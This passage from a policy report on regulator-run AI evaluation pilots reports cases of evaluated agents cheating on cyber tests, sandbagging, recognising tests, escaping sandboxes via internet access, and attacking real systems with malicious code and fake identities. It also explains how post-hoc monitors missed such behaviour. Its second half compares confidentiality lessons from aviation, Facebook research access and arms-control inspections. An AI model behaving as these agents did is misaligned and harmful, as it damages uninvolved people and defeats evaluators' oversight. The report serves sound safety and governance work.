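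But evaluators who never depart from the protocol will find only the problems they anticipated. Brundage and colleagues want preregistration and predefined criteria, but they also want auditors to choose their own methods and adjust the scope when something new appears. They argue that a narrow scope can let a company keep its commitments in form but not in substance. NIST has also moved towards customised testing. In August 2026 it published a draft framework to help organisations build their own evaluations instead of using one-size-fits-all tests, according to ANSI's *NIST Seeks Comments on New AI Evaluation Framework* (2026). Customised testing is probably right for a hospital choosing an AI system, but a regulator that designed a new test for every developer would struggle to treat them equally.

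The International Network recommends scoring every model's answers in the same way, but allows different prompts and settings when the aim is to find out what each model can do. A regulator could therefore give each model the prompts that suit it best and still compare the scores, provided it made a similar effort with each.

The parties should set aside time to investigate unexpected results. A test of 20 working days, for example, could have ten days for tuning, five for scored runs and five for this follow-up. Only the scored runs would count towards the trigger. If the evaluators noticed a suspicious pattern during the follow-up days, they would have to confirm it with fresh questions and a new protocol. A working attack on a hospital's software needs no such confirmation, since one is enough to cause harm. The urgent-danger clause in the confidentiality agreement should apply to it on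 any day of the test.

The regulator may need to change the protocol, for instance if a group of tasks turns out to be impossible. It should notify the developer before repeating the runs, give its reasons and report the results under both the old and the new rules. The developer should be able to put an objection on the record but not veto the change, because a veto could hold the regulator to a broken test.

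## What can make a test misleading or unsafe?

A good protocol doesn't guarantee an accurate score. The model may have seen the questions before, recognise that it is being tested, or deliberately underperform, and the evaluator may not have tried hard enough. In 2026, models in several tests also broke into, or tried to attack, systems belonging to people who had nothing to do with the tests.

### Questions the model has already seen

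Contamination usually raises a model's score. On a test of dangerous knowledge, a higher score makes the model look more dangerous than it is, so the developer has reason to object. On a test of whether the model refuses harmful requests, a higher score makes the model look safer than it is, which should worry the regulator.

A model is usually exposed to test questions in training, but with internet access it can also look up answers during the test. In July 2026, agents that OpenAI was testing on a set of hacking tasks called ExploitGym accessed the internet without permission. According to OpenAI's *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026), some of them read the published paper and code behind the test, and most had already got the correct answer by cheating. Agents also copied private test data from Hugging Face into a public dataset, where other developers could have collected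 it for training.

A pilot can check for contamination by rewriting a sample of the tasks, changing names and details but trying to keep the difficulty the same. If the model solves 60% of the originals and 35% of the rewritten tasks, it has probably memorised some answers. The rewritten tasks might be harder, though, so the regulator should also give both sets to people who have seen neither. If people do equally well on both, the regulator should rely on the model's score on the rewritten tasks.

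### A test that tries too little

Weak elicitation makes a dangerous model look less capable than it is. Limits on computing power are a common cause. AISI found that raising the usual limits changed how capable AI agents appeared, how difficult a task they could solve, and how fast the leading models seemed to be improving.

A pilot could run some of its tasks with the planned computing budget, then with three and ten times as much. If the score rises from 20% to 30% to 40%, the regulator has only a minimum estimate of what the model can do. If the score levels off, there is less reason to think that computing power limited it, though better tools or prompts might still raise it. The parties should also agree on how much a realistic attacker could spend, because otherwise the regulator could always ask for a larger budget.

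Strong elicitation can conflict with safety. AISI had model filters switched off and allowed internet access in its cyber tests because it wanted to measure what a capable attacker could do. This made the tests more realistic but also let models reach real people.

### Models that recognise a test

Evaluation awareness is a model's recognition that someone is testing it. Apollo Research and OpenAI reported in September 2025 that the rate of evaluation awareness rose from 2% to 20.6% in an experimental OpenAI training run. Suppose a model gives harmful advice in 10% of conversations, but never when it recognises a test. If it recognises 2% of tests, the evaluator measures a rate of 9.8%. At 20.6%, the measured rate falls to 7.9%, although the model is no safer. At 90%, it falls to 1%, and the evaluator learns almost nothing useful from the test.

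A model's awareness that it is being evaluated is difficult to measure. *EvalDetectBench* (Li, Ochwang'i and colleagues, 2026) tested how well models recognise evaluations, using transcripts from both evaluations and ordinary use, and reports that frontier models can often tell when they are being evaluated. But the choice of model that generated the ordinary transcripts accounted for 11.25% of the variance in the measurements and could change which model ranked highest. A prompt that measured one model's awareness well could also do little better than guessing on another. A regulator therefore shouldn't directly compare awareness figures from different studies.

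The tool works with any test compatible with Inspect, AISI's open-source testing software, so the people running a pilot could check how recognisable their test is before using it. A model can also recognise a test from its environment. In April 2026, AISI reported that an agent in one of its isolated test environments had identified the institute by name and inferred who was operating it, despite AISI's initial countermeasures.

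A model that thinks it is in a test doesn't always behave better. In one hacking exercise, Anthropic told Claude Mythos 5 that it was in a simulation without internet access, but it did have access. The model uploaded malicious software to a public library while writing in its visible reasoning that everything was simulated. In a September 2026 analysis, Anthropic showed the outputs from that run to separate copies of the model, one at a time. The copies judged 79% of the outputs to be evidence of real systems, whereas the original had clearly made that judgment in about 1% of its actions.

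Anthropic then replayed the run from just before the model committed to the upload. When Anthropic added evidence that the target was real, the share of replies acknowledging that possibility rose from about 11% to 88%, but the model still acted outside the exercise about 45% of the time, as it had without the evidence. Telling the model directly that the host was on the public internet stopped the upload by the original route, although in 22% of replays the model looked for a simulated way to do it. A model's claim to be in a simulation is therefore weak evidence about why it acted.

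*Alignment Investigation of Mythos 5's behaviour* (Järviniemi, Souly and colleagues, 2026) studied another incident by recreating it in a simulation. Mythos 5 frequently attacked people even in situations where it said, when asked directly, that this would harm real people. The Indian Express' *UK’s AI safety institute finds Mythos 5 kept targeting real people* adds that the model's faulty justifications always favoured the conclusion that its targets were simulated. If the model had been honestly confused, it would probably have made mistakes in both directions. Järviniemi and colleagues recommend treating bad behaviour as important evidence even when the model's reasoning mentions a simulation.

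Good behaviour in a test is hard to interpret because the model may have recognised the test. When Anthropic simulated an exercise with no permitted solution, Claude Mythos 5 was willing to take a severely harmful action about 80% of the time, compared with about 30% for Claude Opus 5 and Claude Mythos 5.1. XenoSpectrum's *Anthropic's Claude Mythos 5 Used Fake Accounts to Push Malicious Code* (2026) reports that AISI and Anthropic disagree about whether newer models behave better because of their training or because they recognise tests. A pilot should report how often the model wrote that it was being tested, and repeat some tasks after changing the clues that could reveal the test. A model that never wrote this may still have recognised the test, because its visible reasoning is incomplete.

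### Models that underperform on purpose

Sandbagging, like weak elicitation, lowers a model's score, but better prompts may not correct it. It can occur without a model scheming against its evaluators. Taylor and colleagues note that a developer could cause it by accident, for example with a shallow unlearning method that hides dangerous knowledge without removing it. Training a model to stop refusing could also remove its explicit refusals but leave it giving deliberately poor answers. If a developer made its helpful-only version this way, the regulator could mistake those answers for a lack of ability.

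*Below-Chance Blindness* (2026) tries a method that psychologists use to detect patients who fake poor memory. On a 200-question test with four options per question, someone who guesses every answer should get about 50 right. Guessing would produce 30 or fewer correct answers less than once in a thousand tests, so a model that scored 30 would probably know many of the answers and be avoiding them.

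Checking for below-chance scores failed to detect sandbagging in small models. When told to underperform, they favoured particular answer positions instead of avoiding correct answers. A more capable model could also evade the check by aiming for exactly 25%, the score expected from random guessing. A score far below chance is strong evidence of sandbagging, but an ordinary low score doesn't rule it out.

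Looking inside the model doesn't reliably show whether it is hiding an ability either. *Eliciting sandbagged LLM capability via structural interventions on attention-head functional networks* (2026) reviews research showing that probes work differently on different models and are poor at recognising unfamiliar kinds of deception. Fine-tuning the model on a few correct examples is still the most practical check for a pilot, and it restored the hidden ability in Taylor and colleagues' contest. The regulator should also compare its scores with the developer's internal ones, since a large unexplained difference would justify more tests.

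### Tests that reached real systems

In July 2026, AISI reported that it had found models cheating in every cyber capability evaluation it ran. Cheating can also become a safety problem if the model looks for a solution on someone else's computer. The same month, three organisations discovered that models in hacking tests had acted on real outside systems.

| | OpenAI's own tests | Tests built by Irregular for Anthropic | AISI's tests |
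|---|---|---|---|
| Internet access | Blocked, but the models got round the controls | Open by mistake | Open on purpose |
| Safeguards | Reduced | Usual filters and monitoring off | Cyber filters off |
| Who was affected | Hugging Face, a customer of the cloud company Modal, and OpenAI | Three organisations, plus others in an incident found later | A software maintainer and other users of the code-sharing site GitHub |
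| Who found out | Hugging Face disclosed the attack on 16 July; OpenAI's security alert came on 19 July | Anthropic, in a review that began on 23 July | AISI's security team, on 28 July |

Axios' *OpenAI saw warning signs weeks before Hugging Face breach* (2026) reports that the company missed several warning signs and failed to act on them. In late May, one of its teams saw agents leaving each other messages and using the internet without permission, but the leaders who handled a security incident on 5 July didn't know how significant this was. Staff repaired some of the weaknesses and restarted the cyber tests, and the agents broke into Hugging Face within about a week. Outside investigators were asked to examine only the period from 7 to 13 July, according to Fortune's *OpenAI publishes technical report on how its agents hacked Hugging Face* (2026). A pilot should let independent investigators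 examine any earlier events that the evidence points to.

Difficult tasks made the problem worse. Before the incident, OpenAI's models had never solved 198 of the 898 ExploitGym tasks, and these made up 93% of the tasks the agents discussed on their message board. Some of these tasks may have been unsolvable, which put the agents under pressure to look for solutions elsewhere.

Anthropic started searching its own records after OpenAI's disclosure. *Investigating three real-world incidents in our cybersecurity evaluations* (2026) reports that the company reviewed 141,006 test runs and found three incidents across six of them. Anthropic had told the models they had no internet access, but because of a misunderstanding with Irregular, they did. In the most serious case, Claude Opus 4.7 got into a company's database with several hundred rows of real data. The two affected organisations that Anthropic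 initially managed to reach hadn't noticed anything.

The review missed some runs. In August, while collecting transcripts for an investigation by METR, Anthropic found a fourth incident, from January. It then searched about 481 million transcripts and found no other cases as serious. Before this, Anthropic had usually run automated checks on only a sample of evaluation transcripts after the tests, so an attack could go unnoticed for months.

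AISI's *Incident Report* describes an incident during a comparison of seven models over 122 runs. In ten of those runs, agents took 19 actions outside the permitted scope, 17 by Mythos 5 and two by OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol. In the worst case, Mythos 5 tried to insert malicious code into a public software project and created fake identities to persuade a maintainer to approve it. The maintainer refused, and AISI found no resulting harm. Some runs had a faulty prompt that made the task look impossible without leaving the permitted scope, but the model also misbehaved when it had the instructions it needed.

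AISI stopped all the runs within an hour of its security alert, but the unwanted activity had started three days earlier, on 25 July. AISI had general security monitoring but no system designed to watch this test as it ran.

Anthropic stopped its cyber evaluations on 23 July and publicly disclosed the reason on 30 July. AISI's test of the company's model went wrong between those dates. Published accounts don't establish whether Anthropic warned AISI privately. A pilot should require a developer that halts a test for safety reasons to immediately warn everyone else testing the same model, even before it has confirmed the cause.

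The Indian Express reports that Meta, Google and the Chinese company Moonshot AI have also disclosed undesired behaviour by AI agents. In *Anthropic's Mythos 5 ignored risks, targeted real GitHub project in test*, Kumari lists an incident with Meta's Muse Spark among the cases that exposed weak test environments and access controls.

### Who has to contain the model?

An agreement should name one person at the organisation running the test environment who is responsible for containment. If an evaluator works on the developer's premises, that organisation will usually be the developer. Anthropic and Irregular could each have checked the internet connection, but neither noticed that it was open. The other party should therefore have a right to inspect the environment, but the named person should remain responsible.

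Anthropic's *Improving our alignment and security efforts* (2026) describes practices the company now requires of outsiders who test its pre-release models with reduced cyber safeguards. They must keep the test off the internet by default, check the isolation before every evaluation, and confirm that the tasks are solvable. Their prompts must also state, as instructions, which targets and actions are allowed. If someone has left a connection open, the statement "you do not have internet access" is false and may convince the model that real websites are simulated, but the instruction "You should not access the internet" is still useful.

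Some tests will still need the internet. AISI now requires staff to justify that access and is adding finer network controls to its cyber tests. A pilot could provide copies of the websites a task needs and allow a live connection only if the regulator approves it in writing and a monitor can block unexpected traffic. These limits may lower the model's score, so the report should state them.

Monitoring has to happen during the test and should cover actions and network traffic as well as the model's reasoning. Anthropic found that a monitor it had designed to review reasoning after the fact would have missed the Mythos 5 upload, because the monitor also accepted the model's claims that everything was simulated. In Anthropic's tests, its new live monitors reliably caught this kind of behaviour.

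The stop rule can't depend on the model obeying an instruction. When Anthropic reminded Mythos 5 of the task's limits immediately before its next action, the model stopped 90% of the time, but only 40% if it had taken three more turns since the reminder. A pilot needs a control outside the model that either party can use to end the run. Any unexplained contact with an outside system should stop all similar runs, and nobody should restart them until the parties know what happened and have checked earlier logs for the same behaviour.

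If the developer has agreed not to log the test for confidentiality reasons, it can't later search the transcripts for an attack, so the evaluator has to keep a complete record. The evaluator should also run the monitor that sees secret questions and give the developer only what it needs to respond to an alert. A developer that controls the model's servers can still watch for unusual traffic and cut the connection.

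Affected people need to hear about an incident quickly, even if neither party understands it yet. Anthropic identified its first three incidents on Friday 24 July and notified the organisations on Monday 27 July. A 24-hour limit would be better, because people whose passwords have leaked need to change them promptly, even on a weekend. The notice should give the time, the affected systems and the immediate repairs.

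Damage to outsiders and leaked secrets need separate liability terms. A software maintainer who never joined the pilot hasn't accepted its risks and can't be bound by a compensation limit agreed by the developer and evaluator. The organisation running the environment should arrange insurance and pay the initial costs, then recover a share from the other party if that party caused the accident, for example by withholding a warning about the model. Otherwise, a misunderstanding like the one between Anthropic and Irregular could leave the victim waiting while each organisation blames the other. For a small evaluator, the government may need to cover losses above the insurance limit.

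### An accident can end access

Anthropic stopped all cyber evaluations on 23 July, the day it started its review. Anthropic later said that it had paused internal tests briefly and external cyber tests of pre-release models for longer. Reuters reported on 31 August that the external tests had resumed after a pause of "several weeks". Axios reported in *Anthropic paused some AI training after Claude took unauthorized actions* (2026) that Anthropic also paused some training.

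Stopping was sensible, since nobody could be sure that the other environments were safe. But a four-week halt would use up an entire test of 20 business days, and the developer could release the model before the evaluators returned. The agreement should therefore guarantee evaluators the days of access they had left when the halt began, and state who decides when testing can resume. If the model's release depends on the result, the developer should delay the release too.

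The parties can separate hacking tests from written biology tests beforehand, so that an accident in one doesn't stop the whole pilot. If the hacking tests are halted, evaluators can still score written biology answers from a model that has no tools or network access, because it can't attack another computer.

Anthropic resumed external tests on condition that evaluators follow its new practices. Most of these practices are sensible, but together they also let the developer influence whether a regulator can use the internet or a particular tool. If the regulator has its own containment rules and an independent expert to check them, the developer will have less reason to impose conditions that also weaken the test.

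## What have pilots in aviation, social media and arms control shown about confidentiality?

Airlines, social media companies and governments with weapons programmes have let outsiders examine things they wanted to keep secret. Some of these arrangements began more than 30 years ago, so we can see which promises lasted and what people learned from the access.

### Flight data and the fear of punishment

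Airliners record their speed, altitude, engine temperature and many other measurements. By the early 1990s, several foreign airlines had spent decades studying recordings of ordinary flights, while American investigators used recordings mainly after crashes. The Federal Aviation Administration (FAA), which regulates American aviation, wanted US airlines to use the recordings to find problems before they caused accidents. This practice became known as Flight Operational Quality Assurance (FOQA).

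GAO's *Aviation Safety* (1997), a report by Congress's auditors, describes the procedure for reviewing flight data. A modern aircraft could supply 200 to 500 kinds of measurement. Software checked each flight for 40 to 80 predefined events, such as descending too fast on approach, and a team of analysts and pilots examined the flights it flagged. Most of the pilots on a typical team also represented the pilots' union. If the team needed an explanation, a union representative contacted the crew.

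Airlines and pilots feared that the FAA could use the data to punish them and that airlines could use it to discipline pilots. They also feared that journalists could get it from the FAA through freedom-of-information requests and that lawyers for crash victims could demand it in court.

In February 1995 the head of the FAA promised in a letter not to use FOQA information in enforcement against participating airlines or their employees, although the agency could still act on evidence from other sources. That July the FAA began a three-year, $5.5 million demonstration and bought recorders for 15 Boeing 737s at each of three airlines (United, US Airways and Continental). To become a full partner, an airline had to sign a nondisclosure agreement and reach a deal with its pilots' union. Alaska Airlines was slower to reach that deal and had received no equipment from the project by December 1997.

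The union agreements generally barred airlines from using the data to discipline crew members, and required them to remove identifying details, usually within seven days. Three of the four airlines with programmes destroyed the detailed data within 30 days. FAA officials looked at combined trends on the airlines' premises, and the agency received no copies.

Even with this limited access, the FAA learned something useful. One airline found that its aircraft unusually often descended too fast on the approach to one runway because air traffic control was keeping them too high. The airline told the FAA, and the approach was changed. Another airline found more deviations when pilots flew visually than when they flew by instruments, and reconsidered its training. These are the airlines' own accounts, and GAO had no comparable group of airlines without FOQA to measure the benefit against.

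Airlines also had a commercial reason to take part. An early estimate put the yearly savings for 50 aircraft at $1.65 million, against costs of about $760,000. Only $165,000 of the savings came from avoiding accidents, and the rest came from fuel and engine maintenance.

### What the FAA gave up in 2001

The unions thought a letter was too weak and wanted a regulation. FAA lawyers thought the agency could not lawfully promise to ignore data showing that an aircraft was unfit to fly or a pilot unqualified. The pilots replied that an existing rule, which had no exceptions, already stopped the FAA from using cockpit voice recordings in this way.

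The other two fears were harder to remove. In 1996 Congress barred the FAA from disclosing voluntarily submitted safety information if disclosure would discourage people from providing it and withholding it was consistent with the agency's duties. Courts gave airlines less protection. After fatal crashes near Charlotte in 1994 and Cali in 1995, airlines argued that their voluntary safety reports were privileged as self-criticism. Both courts rejected that argument, but one limited how the documents could be used, and the other recognised a new, weaker privilege that a plaintiff could overcome by showing enough need.

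In July 2000 the FAA proposed a compromise, giving up "punitive" enforcement action based on FOQA data but keeping the right to take "remedial" action. Most commenters objected strongly, and a joint comment from airline and pilot groups said the remedial part would destroy the programme. Congress had already told the FAA to propose protection for everything except criminal or deliberate acts. FAA's *Flight Operational Quality Assurance Program* (2001), the final rule, dropped the distinction. Except for criminal or deliberate acts, the FAA would not use data from an approved programme in any enforcement action against the airline or its employees.

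In return, an airline had to follow a plan approved by the FAA, submit combined data, and report any corrective action it took. If the airline ignored a problem in its data, the FAA could withdraw approval, but only data collected after the withdrawal would lose protection. The FAA could still punish violations its inspectors saw themselves, and it planned to use the combined data to decide where to send them.

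The rule made protection from public disclosure depend on a separate order, which the FAA still had to propose, although FlightGlobal reported at the time that the rule itself protected the data. Twelve operators had FOQA programmes when the rule came out, and *Preventive Fusion* (Rosenkrans, 2008) counted twenty airlines with them in 2008. The legal protection probably helped, since airlines had threatened to leave without it, but cheaper and better recording equipment may have too.

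### A database that inspectors couldn't use

In 2007 the FAA began combining data from many airlines in a system called Aviation Safety Information Analysis and Sharing (ASIAS). The MITRE Corporation, which runs a research centre for the agency, holds the confidential data. Airlines remove company and crew names before submitting data, and a board that includes airlines, manufacturers and unions approves every analysis.

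Airlines trusted this arrangement enough to join. *FAA's Safety Data Analysis and Sharing System Shows Progress* (2013), an audit by the US Department of Transportation's Office of Inspector General, found that membership had grown from 11 airlines to 44. The system had data from more than nine million flights, but this covered only about 41% of commercial airline operations.

But most of the FAA's own inspectors never saw any of the confidential data, including national trends with the names removed. About 70 accounts gave FAA staff access, mainly for people on the committees that ran the programme. Of the 292 inspectors and analysts who answered a survey and knew about the system, 74% said anonymised national trends would improve their oversight. In 2009 the FAA promised to provide these trends by the end of 2010, then moved the date to December 2015. DOT Office of Inspector General (2021)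 found that inspectors still lacked them, although the system by then included airlines responsible for 99% of operations.

It is hard to measure how much confidentiality improved safety. The DOT Office of Inspector General credited confidential ASIAS data for five of the 76 safety improvements that a joint government and industry team had identified since 2007. One of the five aimed to reduce unnecessary warnings about high ground, a problem first studied in Northern California. Five is modest for such a large system, but the count leaves out any problems airlines fixed themselves after studying their own flights.

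Collecting data also does little good if nobody looks for patterns in it. In January 2025 an army helicopter and an airliner collided near Washington's Reagan National Airport, killing all 67 people aboard. *On The NTSB Final Report on the DCA Midair Collision* (Homendy, 2026) reports that FAA data from January 2018 to February 2025 showed 4,067 encounters within 1,000 feet between airplanes and helicopters on two local routes, 348 of them within 500 feet. An accident investigator said the FAA had mostly reviewed such events one at a time for rule violations and had missed the pattern (Washington Examiner, *NTSB*). The FAA already had these records, so confidentiality can't explain why it missed the danger.

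On balance, the FAA made a reasonable bargain. It gave up the right to punish people using data it probably would never have received otherwise, and it kept its ordinary inspections. The later ban on showing inspectors anonymous trends is much harder to defend, because it withheld useful information without protecting any identifiable pilot.

An AI regulator should copy only part of the bargain. It could promise not to fine a developer for problems the developer honestly reveals during a pilot, except deliberate violations, but it should keep the power to delay or restrict a dangerous model. The FAA proposed a similar distinction between punitive and remedial action in 2000 and dropped it in 2001. The distinction matters more for AI because the main reason to test a model before release may be so that regulators can stop the release.

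### Facebook's promise to researchers

In March 2018 the public learned that the political consultancy Cambridge Analytica had obtained data on tens of millions of Facebook users through a researcher's app. The following month Facebook agreed to a plan by Gary King of Harvard and Nathaniel Persily of Stanford to let academics study how social media affects democracy. Their organisation was called Social Science One.

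Researchers wanted to know what people saw and shared on Facebook, while the company had to protect its users' privacy and its own commercial secrets. King and Persily proposed using a group of senior academics as intermediaries. These academics would sign confidentiality agreements, find out what data Facebook had, and decide with the company what to release. They would give up the right to publish research based on their privileged access. Other researchers would then apply for the data, with funding from charitable foundations, and could publish their papers without Facebook's approval.

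These terms were good for independence, but they didn't settle whether Facebook could lawfully release the data. The EU's General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR) took effect in May 2018, a month after the agreement, and the company's lawyers worried that sharing the data would violate it. In August 2019 the foundations gave Facebook until the end of September to provide the promised data. That December the project's leaders and its European advisers publicly called the situation untenable. Facebook released the main dataset in February 2020, after about twenty months of work that King and Persily had expected to take about two.

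Some of the caution was justified, because Facebook had just been through a scandal over data it had let a researcher's app collect. But privacy law can also be a convenient reason to delay. The European Data Protection Supervisor, which oversees privacy in the EU's own institutions, warned in January 2020 that powerful companies should not misuse data protection to escape accountability. An early ruling on the legal question by a neutral authority would have saved a lot of time.

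### Noise and missing people

The dataset covered about 38 million web addresses shared on Facebook, with counts of how many users in different groups had viewed, clicked or shared each one. Facebook added random noise to the counts, using a method called differential privacy. The noise makes it very hard to tell from the published numbers whether a particular person clicked on a particular link.

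The noise also distorts research in a predictable way. Suppose a researcher wants to know how strongly views of a link predict some other outcome. If the true number of views varies between links with a standard deviation of *S*, and the noise added to it has a standard deviation of *σ*, a simple analysis gives

estimated effect = true effect × *S*²/(*S*² + *σ*²)

If *S* and *σ* are both 1,000, the estimated effect is half the true one. If *σ* is 500 instead, the estimate is 80% of the true one. Facebook published the amount of noise, so researchers could correct for it, and Georgina Evans and King published a method for doing so. The corrected estimates are less precise than those from clean data, so small groups and rare events remain hard to study.

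A much worse problem became public in September 2021. Facebook had told researchers that the data covered all its American users, but about half of them were missing. The missing users were those whose political leanings Facebook couldn't determine because they engaged too little with political pages. Fabio Giglietto of the University of Urbino noticed the problem when he compared the dataset with Facebook's published report on its most popular content. The company apologised and blamed a technical error.

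Researchers could correct for the noise, but not for an omission they didn't know about. Suppose politically active users click on a false story 6% of the time and everyone else 2% of the time. If the groups are equally large, the true rate is 4%, but the incomplete data gives 6%. A larger sample would reduce the margin of error without bringing the estimate closer to 4%.

Facebook's confidentiality agreement, academic committee and advanced privacy method did not expose the mistake. Giglietto caught it because he had a second source. In an AI pilot, an evaluator who receives a developer's records should likewise check some of them against a source the developer didn't prepare for the test, such as the evaluator's own logs or the public version of the model.

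### "Independence by permission"

Facebook tried a closer collaboration with outside academics to study the 2020 American election. Talia Stroud of the University of Texas and Joshua Tucker of New York University led the academics, who worked with the company's own researchers. The team registered its plans before seeing the results. The academics had the final say over the papers they led and took no pay from Facebook, which could review drafts for privacy and legal problems. Company staff handled the raw data, so most of the academics never worked with it directly.

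This arrangement allowed experiments that no outsider could have done alone. In one, the company showed 23,377 consenting users about a third less content from politically like-minded sources. The change had no measurable effect on eight attitudes the team had chosen beforehand, including political polarisation. The first four papers appeared in *Science* and *Nature* in July 2023.

The project had also invited an outside observer, Michael Wagner of the University of Wisconsin–Madison. He wrote in *Science* that the research was rigorous and trustworthy, but that the project shouldn't be a model for later ones. The academics had "independence by permission", because Meta decided that the study would happen and influenced its agenda. Meta's staff also knew far more about the data than the academics did, so the academics couldn't ask for records they didn't know existed.

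Registering the analyses in advance made it difficult to hide an unwelcome result, and Meta couldn't veto a conclusion. The company also let Wagner watch and criticise the project in public. These safeguards are a good answer to the charge that Meta bought favourable findings, but they don't address Wagner's main point that the next study still depends on Meta's willingness to host it.

A later dispute showed why outsiders need to know what else is happening on a company's systems. Another of the experiments compared Facebook's usual feed with a chronological one. In 2024 a team led by Chhandak Bagchi of the University of Massachusetts Amherst pointed out that Meta had temporarily changed its usual algorithm around the election to limit misinformation. The experiment had therefore compared the chronological feed with an unusually cautious version of the usual one, and its result might not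 apply at other times. An AI developer could cause the same problem by tightening its filters during a test and relaxing them afterwards, so its promise to announce changes should cover temporary ones too.

### How Article 40 changed the terms

Voluntary access to Meta's data also proved easy to withdraw. In August 2024 the company closed CrowdTangle, a tool that journalists and academics had used for years to follow public posts. Meta offered a replacement with stricter rules on who could use it.

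The EU's Digital Services Act gives researchers a legal route to platform data instead. Article 40 applies to platforms and search engines with at least 45 million monthly users in the EU. A researcher applies to a national regulator called a Digital Services Coordinator. The coordinator in the country where the platform has its EU base makes the final decision and, if it approves the application, orders the platform to provide the data. Many of the largest platforms have their EU base in Ireland, so the Irish regulator does much of this work.

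Applicants must belong to a research organisation, be independent of commercial interests, disclose their funding and show that they can keep the data secure. Their research must concern systemic risks in the EU, such as threats to elections or public health, or the measures platforms take against them. They must also commit to making their results available to the public for free.

A platform has 15 days to ask the coordinator to change the request, and can do so only if it doesn't have the data or if access would create significant security weaknesses or expose confidential information such as trade secrets. It must also suggest another way to meet the researcher's need. The coordinator, rather than the platform, then has 15 days to decide.

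The detailed rules took effect on 29 October 2025, so 2026 is the first full year researchers can get non-public data this way. Under the rules, platforms must publish an overview of the data they hold, which partly solves the problem Wagner described. The coordinator sets the conditions of access, which can include a secure computing environment, and a platform that disputes the decision can ask for mediation.

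The Commission has begun enforcing a separate part of Article 40, which covers data that is already public. In December 2025 it fined X €120 million for several violations of the Act, including obstructing researchers' access to public data. Researchers who seek access under the Act may still wait months for a decision, but a platform can no longer end a study just because it has lost interest.

The same structure would suit some records in an AI pilot. A developer that considered a document too secret to share would have a short deadline to explain why and propose an alternative, such as letting the evaluator read it on site. A regulator or an independent referee would then decide.

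### Practising inspections before a treaty

In the 1980s governments were negotiating a worldwide ban on chemical weapons. The treaty needed inspections because factories that make pesticides or medicines use some of the same chemicals and equipment as weapons plants. In 1984 the United States proposed letting inspectors go almost anywhere at short notice. This alarmed chemical companies, which wanted to protect their production methods, and defence ministries, which wanted to protect secrets about nuclear weapons, codes and aircraft.

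The negotiators in Geneva asked governments to find out by experiment what inspectors needed to see. In the late 1980s, governments in both Cold War blocs ran "national trial inspections", mostly at civilian chemical plants. In a typical trial, a government chose a willing company, agreed on the scope, sent a team to play the inspectors, and reported the lessons to the negotiators. The inspectors usually came from the same country as the plant, so a leak would have done less harm than in a real inspection.

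Britain also practised "challenge" inspections at some of its own military sites, simulating the kind a suspicious country could demand. The hosts removed papers, covered sensitive equipment and let the inspectors choose a random sample of similar buildings to enter. British officials concluded that hosts could give inspectors useful access and still protect unrelated secrets, even at very sensitive sites. The United States backed away from its original proposal in 1991, and the Chemical Weapons Convention, which countries began signing in January 1993, adopted the British approach under the name "managed access".

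Random selection protects most of a site's secrets, but it finds large violations more reliably than small ones. Suppose a depot has 100 similar buildings and ten contain illegal weapons. Inspectors who enter ten buildings at random have about a 67% chance of finding at least one with weapons. If they enter 30, the chance is about 98%. But if all the weapons are in one building, entering 30 gives them only a 30% chance of finding it.

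### The rules on managed access

The Convention's annex on verification lists measures a host may take during a challenge inspection. Several have plausible counterparts in a model test:

| Measure in the Convention | Possible counterpart in an AI pilot |
|---|---|
| Remove sensitive papers and cover displays or equipment | Black out unrelated parts of code or documents |
| Log off computers and switch off data displays | Close systems that hold other models |
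| Analyse samples only for the presence or absence of listed chemicals and their breakdown products | Release only an agreed type of result |
| Let inspectors choose a percentage or number of buildings at random | Let evaluators choose a random share of safety-test transcripts |
| In exceptional cases, let only individual inspectors enter an area | Let one vetted evaluator read about training methods |

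A host that hides an item from inspectors still has to make every reasonable effort to show that the item is unrelated to the suspected violation. The host might lift part of a cover, or let an inspector look into a room from the doorway. A developer that refused to show its training code would similarly have to offer other evidence for any claim the code was supposed to prove.

The treaty also requires the host to let inspectors inside the site within 108 hours of their arrival in the country, and it limits the inspection to 84 hours unless both sides agree to extend it. Inspectors can monitor what leaves the site while they wait. The delay gives the host time to protect its secrets, but a host that is cheating could use it to get rid of evidence.

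A separate annex covers confidentiality. Staff of the Organisation for the Prohibition of Chemical Weapons (OPCW), which carries out the inspections, sign secrecy agreements that last for five years after they leave. A special commission can consider disputes between a member state and the OPCW over leaks. But the OPCW isn't liable if its staff leak a secret, so a company that suffers losses may struggle to get compensation.

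Some countries narrowed the terms after agreeing to them. When the US Senate approved the treaty in 1997, it barred samples taken in the United States from leaving the country for analysis. A 1998 American law lets the president refuse an inspection on national security grounds. If every country did the same, inspectors would have trouble investigating the governments with the most to hide.

The OPCW routinely inspects declared chemical plants, but no country requested a challenge inspection in the treaty's first 25 years. Managed access has therefore worked in exercises, but its rules for challenge inspections, the hardest case, have never been tested on an unwilling host. An AI pilot with a friendly developer would leave the same gap, which is a reason to include a rehearsal in which the developer's staff try to obstruct the evaluators within the rules.

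### A box that shows only red or green

Confidentiality requirements are stricter for nuclear warheads. A country that dismantles a warhead may want to prove to others that it was real, but it can't let them examine the design. Under the Non-Proliferation Treaty, countries with nuclear weapons must not help others acquire them, and countries without them have promised not to seek such help. A leak could put both sides in breach of the treaty.

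In 2007, Britain and Norway began working on how inspectors could verify that a nuclear warhead had been dismantled without learning its design. In a 2009 exercise in Norway they swapped roles, with Norwegians playing the nuclear-armed country dismantling a weapon and Britons playing the inspectors. A radioactive cobalt source stood in for the warhead's nuclear material, so nobody risked revealing a real design.

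The two countries also built an "information barrier", a device that measures a secret object and shows only an agreed answer. A detector records the gamma rays from a closed container. Nobody sees the detailed measurements, because they could reveal something about the warhead. The device checks whether the rays indicate plutonium, and whether the ratio of plutonium-240 to plutonium-239 is low enough for the material to be weapons-grade. It shows a green light if the object passes both checks and a red light if it doesn't.

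The host needs to trust that the box doesn't secretly store the measurements, and the inspectors need to trust that the host hasn't rigged it to show green. Britain and Norway therefore designed it together from simple, cheap parts, so that both could understand it and make several identical copies. The inspectors can choose at random which copy to use and which to take away and examine. The host keeps the one that measured the warhead, in case it still holds secret data.

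If the host rigs one of ten copies, there is only a 10% chance that the inspectors will choose it for the measurement. Otherwise, it will be among the copies they take apart. If the host rigs more than one, the inspectors are certain to examine at least one rigged copy. This assumes that they can recognise tampering, which is why simplicity matters so much.

A green light doesn't prove that the container holds a warhead, because a plain lump of weapons-grade plutonium would also pass. Inspectors would need seals, cameras and records to show that the object came from a real weapon and that nobody swapped it on the way. Britain and Norway built the device for research, and it hasn't yet become part of a disarmament treaty.

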